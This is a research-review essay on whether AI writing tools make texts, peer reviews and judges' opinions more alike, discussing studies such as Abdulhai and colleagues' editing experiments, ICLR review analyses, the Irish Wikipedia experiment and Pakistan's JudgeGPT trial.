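If models mainly standardize style, they threaten separate checks less than the essay experiments imply. In the largest study to support that view, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. For one experiment, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how widely the scores varied. They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50 per cent across their datasets and models, but that it rose when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

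Rewriting seemed to preserve the content, since the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that models keep a text's core meaning but make its style more uniform.

Comparing embeddings can miss small changes in meaning between a text and its rewrite, because an embedding represents the whole text at once. A rewrite of a long benefits judgment could drop the only sentence about a hospital letter and might still score above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Edits can also shift many essays in the same direction even if each essay stays on its subject.

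Style is also partly tied to viewpoint. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from their texts, including party affiliation in a set of texts from the US Congress. After a model had rewritten the texts, the programs did worse, though still better than chance. When they were wrong, they more often took writers for older people, men and Democrats. The rewriting removed some of the signs that different people had written the texts, though this doesn't mean it changed anyone's political argument.

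The researchers also tracked real writing month by month from 2018. Reddit stories and computer science abstracts became less varied in complexity after ChatGPT's release, and a higher share of apparently AI-written text predicted a later fall in variety. The abstracts were already converging before the release, but converged nearly three times as fast afterwards.

The evidence from news is weaker. In about 380,000 articles from Patch, a community news source, variety fell sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out, but the share of AI text did not significantly predict the decline. Reporters had barely had time to try the tool, so something else may have caused the sudden drop. The data also end a year after the release. Sourati and colleagues suggest that professional editing may limit the effect.

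Papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers, show little sign of lasting convergence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,262 of them. Vocabulary became more varied after language models arrived, but that alone doesn't rule out convergence. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI made Indian writers' vocabulary more varied and so more like the Americans'. Phrases shared between papers are better evidence. They became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but had returned to their historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI writing peaked around 2024 and then became less common, perhaps because authors learned to remove them. Convergence in wording can therefore be temporary, though we can't infer from its disappearance whether the papers' ideas became more or less alike.

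### When AI ideas add variety

In one large experiment, AI made people's ideas more diverse. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants first ranked some example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from other people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT and were sometimes labelled as such. Each person's answer then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

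When many of the examples came from AI, the answers differed more from one another, although they were no more creative. A few AI examples made little or no difference. This may be because people in the chains who saw only human ideas gradually converged on similar answers, and seeing many AI ideas offset that convergence.

Ashkinaze and colleagues note that their participants only saw AI ideas, whereas people in most other experiments worked with a model. This difference may explain part of the conflict between the findings, since Padmakumar and He traced the loss of variety to text the model had written. But Doshi and Hauser's writers also received ideas and then wrote their own stories, which still converged.

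The comparison group probably matters more. The experiments that found a loss compared people who had AI help with people working alone, who had no common source of ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who were already copying one another, so AI added something new.

Reporters in one newsroom may start from the same press release, and officials in one agency may use the same template, so an assistant could broaden what they consider. But a court and a newsroom don't normally draft from each other's work, so a shared assistant could give them a common source they didn't have before. The same tool might therefore increase variety within each institution while making the institutions more alike. None of these experiments measured both effects.

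### Few measurements of conclusions

Most of the measurements concern wording, general similarity of meaning, or the structure of a text. Padmakumar and He come closest to measuring reasons, because they count the points that essays make. Some of their topics call for a verdict, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports, but they compare the essays' points and wording, not the sides they took. The autocomplete experiments about social media and the death penalty measured people's positions, but they used models that researchers had told to favour one side.

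Since Padmakumar and He released all their essays, someone could count how many took each side with and without a model. That would show whether an ordinary assistant makes writers' conclusions more alike, as well as their wording. It would not show what happens in a case like the benefits appeal, where there is a right answer and reaching it depends on noticing the hospital letter.

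## How AI editing changes conclusions in essays and peer reviews

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a March 2026 paper by Abdulhai, White and colleagues, measures which side a text takes when nobody has told the model to favour one. Most of the earlier experiments did not measure this. In the first part, people wrote essays with an ordinary chatbot. In the second, models revised essays that people had already written. The third part examines peer reviews at a scientific conference. Like judges and inspectors, peer reviewers evaluate other people's work and have to give reasons.

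### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific and asked them to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 participants to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini. Those with access could use the model however they liked: 27 had it generate much of their essay, and the other 28 used it lightly, for information or advice, or not at all.

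Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people who wrote without AI. The paper's text gives only this relative rise, but its test statistic (*t* = 2.44) allows a rough estimate of the counts. If the test compared the two proportions directly, about 20 of the 45 unaided essays (44 per cent) and about 20 of the 27 essays by heavy users (74 per cent) were neutral. With those counts, reclassifying two of the heavy users' essays would make the difference statistically insignificant.

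The comparison also isn't randomized, because participants with access to the model chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may be happier to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing, not about money, so it can't show whether this happened. Only the comparison between all 55 people with access and the 45 without is randomized. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the people who wrote alone, about 59 per cent of the 55 essays were neutral, compared with 44 per cent of the 45. In a trial of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance.

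The published transcripts fit both explanations. One participant asked how money leads to happiness, and the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". That participant's essay then argued that money can lead to happiness but is not the primary factor. Another participant pasted in a draft that already said the answer may depend on other things.

If models do make texts more neutral, this would weaken a check on officials in a different way than a shared mistake would. A judge hearing an appeal against a benefit refusal has to decide one way or the other, but a reporter can write that there are arguments on both sides, and readers may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

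A much larger experiment suggests that AI assistance does not generally make writing more neutral. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. Writers could edit this version but did so only 23 per cent of the time, and in 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. Readers who did not know which paragraphs came from AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in the AI versions, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed more alike in the AI versions, as the standard deviation of their apparent confidence fell from 24.1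 to 20.5.

Both results could be right. In the British experiment, people stated a view before the model worked from it, while in the essay trial they could consult the model before forming one. A model may strengthen a position it is given but avoid taking one when given only a question. If so, an official who has already decided to refuse a request would get a more forceful refusal, while one who is undecided would get a survey of the arguments. Neither team tested this by varying whether people formed a view before using the model. The topics may also explain the difference, since "it depends" is a more natural answer to a question about happiness than to one about a policy proposal.

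### How models revise finished essays

The second part of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* avoids the problem of who chooses to use a model by using essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That year, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, complete it from its first paragraph, and expand it.

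They then turned every draft into an embedding. An embedding has too many numbers to plot, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to place the drafts on a two-dimensional map. An arrow runs from each first draft to its revision, and its length shows how far the meaning appears to have moved.

The direction of the arrows matters because movements in different directions can cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three students' revisions move their essays by (0.02, 0.01), (−0.03, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.02). Each essay changes, but the average movement is zero. If a model moves the same essays by (0.30, 0.10), (0.28, 0.12) and (0.32, 0.08), the average movement is (0.30, 0.10). The students' real revisions resembled the first set, with short arrows pointing in many directions. The models' arrows were long and nearly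 parallel, and they ended in a part of the map that contained no human essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the revised essays were also less diverse, but the parallel arrows are better evidence of a shared lean than of lost diversity. If every essay moved by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would not change. All three models moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, a different direction from the neutrality in the first part. A shared lean could still weaken separate checks, because an official and a judge who began with different views could both end up more favourable to the same side.

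The grammar result matters most to anyone who regards light editing as safe, including courts whose rules let judges have their own text rephrased, but the size of the shift depended on whether the models also saw the expert's comments. Measured with one embedding, Gemini shifted the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5-mini by 0.042 when asked to revise for grammar with the comments, but by only 0.012 and 0.013 without them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, which a grammar edit should leave unchanged, so most of the larger shift may come from models acting on the comments.

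The paper's "minimal" instruction has a similar problem, because it was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Measured with a second embedding, and without expert comments, that instruction shifted the essays about five times as far as a grammar edit with GPT-5-mini and nine times as far with Gemini. Asking only for grammar corrections is therefore much safer than the headline finding implies.

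Even when the average shift is small, an edit can reverse the meaning of a single sentence. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason. It kept the statement that America was not ready, but added that this was only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently, which turned the student's verdict into a call for delay. In a court judgment, such a mistake could be a ground of appeal.

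In another example, a student who favoured the cars had listed four objections, including that the technology would not eliminate accidents and could not handle some decisions. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini kept the student's conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they support this with selected examples rather than a count across the 86 essays.

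### Reviews at a machine-learning conference

The third part of the paper looks at reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, to see whether professionals catch such changes. Several researchers score each submitted paper from 0 to 10 and list its strengths and weaknesses. Senior researchers called area chairs then weigh these reviews. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference, or 21 per cent, as AI-generated.

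The reviewers had more at stake than paid volunteers, because area chairs could see their names. It is unclear whether they were breaking a rule. Abdulhai and colleagues say that ICLR prohibited AI-generated reviews, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR among the conferences that allowed reviewers to write with language models.

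Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, with one fully human and one fully AI-generated review per paper. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the AI ones. The gap of 0.30 points is about 7 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point and its main text as 10 per cent. Reviewers choose from scores two points apart, so a gap of this size would result if about one in seven AI reviews gave a score one step higher.

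GPT-4o also picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review from a fixed list. The paper's appendix reports how often each appeared, from which the share of reviews that mentioned it follows:

| What the review mentions | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10.4% | 7.1% |
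| Impact, as a strength | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Reproducibility, as a weakness | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% |

The AI reviews said less about whether a paper was clear or significant and more about whether others could reproduce its results or apply its method elsewhere. The study highlights a 136 per cent rise in mentions of reproducibility as a strength, but this was only from about 2 per cent of reviews to about 4 per cent. The fall in complaints about clarity affects more reviews, possibly because a model can read tangled prose without much trouble and so is less likely to flag writing that a human would find hard to follow.

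Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI-generated reviews resemble one another, which a difference in averages can't show, by comparing reviews of different papers from the same conference. The average similarity was 0.486 among AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among all the others, a small difference (*d* = 0.29) that appeared in all 21 research areas. The difference grew slightly, to 0.35, when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, which suggests that stock phrases in the summaries didn't cause it.

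### Reviewer selection and detector error

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI reviews went to better papers, but it doesn't rule out differences between reviewers. People who hand a review to a model may be busier, less expert or more lenient. Some may also be less confident in English, which would make them more likely to use a model and less likely to criticize someone else's prose.

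Models give generous scores even when no reviewer has chosen to use them. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models reviewed ICLR 2026 papers without human reviewers. Human reviewers had given these papers an average of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8, and Llama and Qwen both gave 7.9. In a simulation with 60 of the conference's papers, Baumann and colleagues likewise found averages of 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude.

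The real AI-generated reviews, however, scored only 0.3 points above the human ones. Perhaps many reviewers chose the score themselves and let the model write the reasons. The hiring experiment by Liu and colleagues showed a similar split. Alternatively, the reviewers who used AI may have been stricter than average, or may have asked the model for a critical review.

There is less evidence on whether selection explains the change in criteria. In a pilot at the AAAI conference, the organizers supplied official AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy but found them poor at judging which problems mattered most. No reviewer had chosen to use AI there, so the models themselves may give less weight to significance. The pilot also suggests that AI is better used to write a separate, labelled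 review, which adds a view without replacing a person's.

Detector error is the other possible explanation. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of automated manuscript scoring, notes that Pangram's figure of 21 per cent comes from an industry report that was not peer reviewed. Random errors would mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so they would not create the observed differences. Errors would probably also be few. If the detector wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the roughly 60,000 other reviews, those 600 would make up less than 4 per cent of the reviews it classed as AI-generated.

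Detector errors linked to writing style are harder to dismiss, because detectors look for phrasing typical of models and are therefore more likely to flag a human reviewer who writes in bland, standard sentences. If such reviewers also score generously and rarely complain about clarity, some of the reported differences would appear even if no one had used AI. The similarity result is especially vulnerable to this problem, since texts selected for typical phrasing will resemble one another.

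Baumann and colleagues avoided detector error by generating the AI reviews themselves, and their simulation showed a much larger effect. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI wrote them and 0.81 when people did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent. Detector error therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but we can learn little from a simulated reviewer working alone about people who edit what a model writes.

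The scores in that simulation are the closest evidence here of correlated judgment. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. (A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) But models that agree are not necessarily making the same mistakes, and human reviewers are a weak standard of correctness. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

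They also found that average human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than average AI scores did. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores rank the two correctly about 82 per cent of the time and the AI scores 71 per cent. Part of this gap may arise because papers received about four reviews each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually draws on more reviews and is less noisy. Area chairs may also have recognized AI reviews and discounted them, which would make AI scores less predictive of decisions but show that area chairs were acting as a check on AI reviews.

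Randomly assigning AI assistance to reviewers would separate the model's influence from the reviewer's. Baumann and colleagues describe such an experiment under way at NeurIPS 2026. Volunteer reviewers either work unaided, use a model freely, or receive a structured form of help. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which condition each came from.

### When the author uses a model too

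Baumann and colleagues also tested what happens when the people under review use AI. They gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The model ran no new experiments, and rewriting each paper cost about 25 cents. Across 60 papers, two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four sets of instructions, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

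The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues conclude that the model improved the papers' style but not their science, and that its more substantial additions were mostly interpretations the results didn't support. They base this on the changes in the text, so some of the increase could still reflect clearer writing that a human reviewer would also reward. Rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.497 to 0.529.

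GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, and both rewriting models were GPT models. This fits earlier findings that models favour text from their own family. If the same preference appears in legal work, an agency that drafts its refusals with a model could receive a more favourable summary from a judge's AI assistant than a claimant who wrote her own appeal, particularly if the assistant is built on the same model.

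## Two field experiments with judges in Ireland and Pakistan

A judge's reasons have more influence than a peer review because later courts may have to follow them. Two field experiments tested how an outside source of text affects working judges. The one in Ireland used Wikipedia, so its results show how a shared text can affect legal reasoning without AI. The one in Pakistan used a chatbot that researchers built for the courts.

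### Wikipedia articles and Irish judgments

For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues worked with law students to write Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions. They published a random half of the articles and kept the rest offline. Ireland suited the experiment because its lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones, and Wikipedia had hardly any articles on Irish cases. The judges didn't know about the experiment, so they weren't reacting to being studied.

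According to MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, the researchers compared how citations changed for the two groups of decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that courts cited each group 50 times a year before the articles appeared, and afterwards cited the decisions without articles 55 times and those with articles 66 times. Without the articles, citations to the second group would presumably also have risen to 55, so the articles account for the other 11, an increase of 20 per cent. MIT News put the real increase at more than 20 per cent and described it as statistically significant.

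Judges also framed the decisions similarly to the articles. Some resemblance is inevitable, because a student and a judge who summarize the same decision will use some of the same words. The unpublished articles, which no judge could have read, provide a baseline for this resemblance.

The rise in citations was especially large for decisions that supported the citing judge's argument. The articles may have helped judges find authorities for a view they already held. Or an article may have shaped a judge's view early on, so that the decision it described then supported it. The reported effects are on wording, framing and the choice of authorities, and don't show that anyone won a case because of Wikipedia.

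The effect appeared mainly in the High Court and was mostly absent in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads were more likely to turn to Wikipedia. This pattern is fairly reassuring about appeals as a check on the High Court, because appeal judges seem to have relied less on the shared source. But they hear only the cases that somebody appeals, and they start from a judgment in which a High Court judge has already selected the relevant precedents.

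Thompson and colleagues also describe how relying on a shared source could make a judge's check ineffective. In their hypothetical case, a judge reads Wikipedia summaries to confirm that the precedents in a defendant's brief are relevant, then paraphrases the summaries in her opinion. If the defendant wrote them, she has checked the defendant's reading of the law against the defendant's own text, while believing the source was independent. The other side can answer the brief but may never learn that the judge read the articles.

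The experiment shows that a common source can make judges' reasoning more alike, but not that it makes them share mistakes. The students who wrote the articles had faculty supervision and access to the same legal materials as judges, and the researchers thought the articles were unlikely to mislead anyone. Some of the extra citations may have improved judgments, if a busy judge found a relevant precedent she would otherwise have missed. One of the researchers, Brian Flanagan, told Legal Cheek that he would expect the same pattern in other common-law countries, and that the influence might be even larger in the UK because Wikipedia covers more of its cases.

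It is hard to predict from the Irish experiment how strongly a chatbot would influence judges. A Wikipedia article gives every reader the same words, and anyone can inspect it. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each judge, so its influence on wording may vary more, but the parties to the case don't see the answer. It can also respond to almost any legal question, whereas the Irish articles covered a limited set of decisions.

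### How the Pakistani trial worked

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built such a chatbot, JudgeGPT, in partnership with Pakistan's judiciary. They recruited 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT for legal research, summaries and drafting, and how to check its answers |
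| Generic training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The groups differ so much in size because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, asked for more places with targeted training. The judges had volunteered, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. The targeted group started in three waves between March 2024 and February 2025, while the other two groups started only in February 2025.

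JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a request, the program chooses search terms and searches short passages from 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. It ranks the passages by keyword and adds the best ten to the request. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to those passages. The model also receives a hidden instruction, the same for every judge, to act as a legal assistant and cite only the cases it is given.

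This design makes convergence plausible. Judges who ask about the same point in similar words will receive much the same ten passages, even if the model phrases its answers differently. A precedent that ranks eleventh will probably not appear in any of the answers. Most of the opinions came from a database that Pakistani judges already used before the trial, but JudgeGPT added a common way of selecting from it.

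Judges who received targeted training used the tool much more than those who took the generic course. Forty weeks after receiving access, they had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts each, on average, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for the generic group. Use later declined, and only 234 of the 1,531 registered users logged in during May 2026.

In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of judges in the control group said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training with JudgeGPT raised this share by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares judges who had a court-specific tool with judges who often used other AI systems. If those systems were also making the control judges' opinions more alike, comparing the groups would underestimate the effect of AI.

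### Cases resolved and appeals

Court records give case numbers by district but not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that in the median district, where this share was 20 per cent, judges resolved 1,848 more cases that year than they would have without the programme. This is 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200 cases.

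This estimate may be too high. In their cost calculation, the researchers convert it to about 38 more cases a month for each judge with the tool, an increase of a third. That is about nine more cases a week, although the judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week on average. The course may have made judges faster in other ways, but much of the increase could have another cause. Trial courts across Pakistan closed about 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The analysis removes this national rise, but it can't fully rule out that districts with more participating judges had a larger share of it for other reasons.

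The appendix also reports an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. The paper does not explain this, but some entries may be counts of judges instead of shares. If the main analysis used the same entries, the 6.3 per cent figure would be wrong.

If judges had worked faster by being careless, more of their decisions might have been appealed. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, and this rate fell by less than 1 per cent when the share of treated judges rose by 20 percentage points. The fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large increase.

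This offers limited reassurance about separate checks, because an overlooked fact may never lead to an appeal. These appeals also go to other judges in the same district court system. About half of the country's trial judges took part, so some of the judges who hear the appeals probably have JudgeGPT too. The researchers don't yet have data on how often higher courts reverse the decisions, because such cases can take years.

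### Changes in the written opinions

Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had written before and after the courses. The trial's original registration, *Courts of Tomorrow* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), described random samples of 50 judgments from before and after the training, but the opinions came from course submissions instead. If judges chose which opinions to submit, they may have sent their best work, and judges who had just learned to polish text with AI may have sent polished examples.

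The table shows the main estimates for targeted training. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Control group | Estimated difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classified as AI-generated | 15.2% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +16.7 |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 | −537 to +328 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
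| Later opinion preferred to earlier one | 42% | +16.9 points | −0.3 to +34.1 |
| Gender bias, from 0 to 3 | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias, from 0 to 3 | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

Only the first row is direct evidence that text from a model entered the opinions. Mehmood and colleagues used an AI-text detector from Pangram, the company whose product also classified the conference reviews. In an opinion of average length, an extra 8.5 percentage points is about 157 words, roughly a paragraph.

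The range for this estimate barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow. To estimate the effect of using JudgeGPT, the researchers used the random assignment to predict which judges had used it. This method gives unreliable ranges when assignment is a poor predictor, as it was among the 191 judges in this comparison. A test designed for that problem, which covers both groups with access to JudgeGPT, gave a *p*-value of 0.16. The results are therefore compatible with no effect in either group. (The paper's main text gives 0.194, but that figure belongs to the quality measure.)

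The 15.2 per cent in the control group is also hard to interpret. It may reflect the judges' use of other chatbots, or the detector may misclassify formulaic legal English as AI text.

The count of legal references is the closest measure of judges' reasons, but it is too imprecise to be useful. The estimated effect ranges from a modest increase to the loss of every reference. A joint test of both groups suggests some change (*p* = 0.037), although neither group's estimate is clear on its own. An appendix also gives an average of about 125 references for what it describes as the same measure, but the main results give about 7. Readability did not change.

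### A language model as the judge of quality

To assess quality, Mehmood and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare the clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model was not told which opinion came first. It rated the later opinion as better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 per cent for the control group. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

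The researchers then asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to rate 90 such pairs. Ignoring ties, the lawyers agreed on which opinion was better 73.0 per cent of the time, and GPT's choices matched theirs 70.6 per cent of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, GPT's choice matched in 75.9 per cent of cases. Guessing would match about 50 per cent of the time, so GPT's choices seem to reflect much of what lawyers value in an opinion. The lawyers' disagreement also shows how subjective the task is.

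But the validation doesn't establish whether GPT's scores are fair to both groups. JudgeGPT and the model that scored the opinions both come from OpenAI, and models tend to score text from their own family higher. GPT's scores could match the lawyers' preferences on most pairs and still slightly favour opinions written with JudgeGPT. The simplest way to check would be to report the lawyers' preferences separately for judges with and without the tool, though 90 pairs would give only a rough answer.

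Neither the model nor the lawyers worked from the case files. In the earlier example of the benefits claimant, a well-organized judgment that omits the hospital letter could score higher than a clumsy one that mentions it. The measure could also count convergence as improvement. If JudgeGPT led judges to organize their opinions in the way GPT-5-mini scores highly, their scores would rise as their opinions became more alike.

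The results on bias have a similar gap. Mehmood and colleagues worried that the tool might change how judges wrote about gender or religion, since language models tend to be socially progressive. They therefore had GPT-5-mini score 4,252 opinions for reasoning biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. The average scores did not change significantly, but the range for gender bias includes a rise or fall of more than half the control group's score.

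Judges' scores can also converge without changing the average. If one judge scored 0 and another 2 before the trial, and both scored 1 afterwards, the average would stay at 1. To detect this, the researchers would need to compare the spread of scores in each group.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs show where a shared tool could influence a case. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the requests of 805 judges by task and calculated each task's share for each judge. On average, 40 per cent of a judge's conversations were general questions about the law, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. Another 17 per cent were requests to improve existing text, 15 per cent to write new text and 12 per cent to provide statutes or precedents. In about 8 per cent, the judge asked what to decide.

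The researchers also sorted the conversations by how much the judge left to the tool. Just over half were requests for information. In about 17 per cent, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted the tool to write or edit something. In about 18 per cent, the judge delegated a substantive part of the work, such as the decision, the reasoning or an opinion based only on the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked JudgeGPT "what should be the fate of case?"

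If a model leans towards one kind of answer, that lean affects decisions most directly when judges delegate them to the model. It can also affect decisions through general legal questions, which is less obvious but more common. Two judges who ask for the legal test for bail may receive the same list of considerations and apply it to different cases, even if neither asks the tool for a decision.

Compared with the generic course, targeted training led judges to use a larger share of their conversations to improve text or summarize documents, and a smaller share to ask general legal questions. The targeted training had warned them that JudgeGPT was most likely to invent answers to such questions. It also seems to have increased the share of requests in which the judge had already decided what the text should say.

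Judges with targeted training sent at least four times as many prompts over the first 40 weeks. Even if the training had halved the share of general legal questions, these judges would have asked about twice as many of them in total. So the training could reduce the risk in a typical conversation while increasing the tool's overall influence on the courts.

The training may also protect judges less from omissions in a summary than from invented citations, which they can check by opening a footnote. Summaries made up only about 4 per cent of the average judge's conversations, so this risk was limited in the trial, but the training encouraged judges to ask for them. Judges asked JudgeGPT to criticize an argument in only about 1.5 per cent of conversations, though such criticism might have shown them a point they had missed.

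The trial provides much better evidence that training changes how judges use AI than that it improves their decisions. An appendix on ethics warns that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions. The reported estimate for judges who had access without that training is positive, but far too uncertain to show either harm or benefit.

### How the opinions could show convergence

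Neither the paper nor its appendices report how similar one judge's opinions are to another's. The plan the researchers registered before the trial listed "argument diversity" as an outcome, but the corresponding results cover only readability and the number of legal references. The term might also have meant the variety of arguments within one opinion rather than differences between judges. The AEA RCT Registry entry also described plans to study how judges cite cases and to match rulings with the chatbot answers each judge had received, but the paper doesn't report these analyses.

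The trial shows that a court system can give about 1,300 judges the same model, the same hidden instruction and the same method for selecting precedents. It is still unknown whether the judges' opinions became more alike. The Irish result gives some reason to expect that they did, especially in their choice of authorities. The Irish effect was concentrated in the court with the heavier workload, and the Pakistani judges typically reported deciding about 80 cases a month.

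The opinions that Mehmood and colleagues have already collected could provide a first test. Researchers could group them by type of case, such as bail applications, and measure the average similarity, *S*, between opinions by different judges. They could then use the same kind of comparison as the Irish experiment:

effect = (*S*<sub>tool, after</sub> − *S*<sub>tool, before</sub>) − (*S*<sub>control, after</sub> − *S*<sub>control, before</sub>)

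A positive result would mean judges with JudgeGPT had converged more than those without it. The researchers should compare judges from different districts, because colleagues in one court may share templates. They should also remove names, quoted statutes and standard court phrases.

The precedents that judges cite would be a more informative measure of their reasons than an overall similarity score. Suppose a set of bail opinions at first contains 12 citations, spread evenly over six precedents. The effective number of precedents, calculated in the same way as the effective number of ideas, is 6. If two precedents later receive five citations each and two others receive one each, the effective number falls to about 3.1. Researchers could then check the chat logs to see whether JudgeGPT had recommended the two dominant precedents to several judges.

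Statistical tests would need to treat the judge as the unit of analysis, because each judge's opinions appear in many pairs. Researchers could randomly reassign the judges to groups a thousand times, recalculate the effect each time, and count how often it was at least as large as the real one. The small control group would make small effects hard to detect. Judges in the later waves could serve as extra controls for the first several months after the first wave began, when they did not yet have access to JudgeGPT.

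Even a clear fall in the number of precedents could be an improvement if judges had previously overlooked the right one. To look for shared mistakes, researchers would have to follow cases to appeal. Lawyers who didn't know which judges had JudgeGPT could read the full files and record the errors in each original decision. Researchers could then check whether appeal judges missed more of these errors when they and the original judge both had the tool than when only one of them did.

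## American federal courts

American federal judges mostly choose their own AI tools, so they share an assistant only if they happen to choose the same one. Pakistan's judiciary, by contrast, gave its judges one chatbot.

### What judges say they use

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short survey in December 2025 to 502 judges, picked at random from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges. They received 112 replies. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Only two judges, or 1.8 per cent, used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two judges said they used it to make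 decisions, and five to inform decisions.

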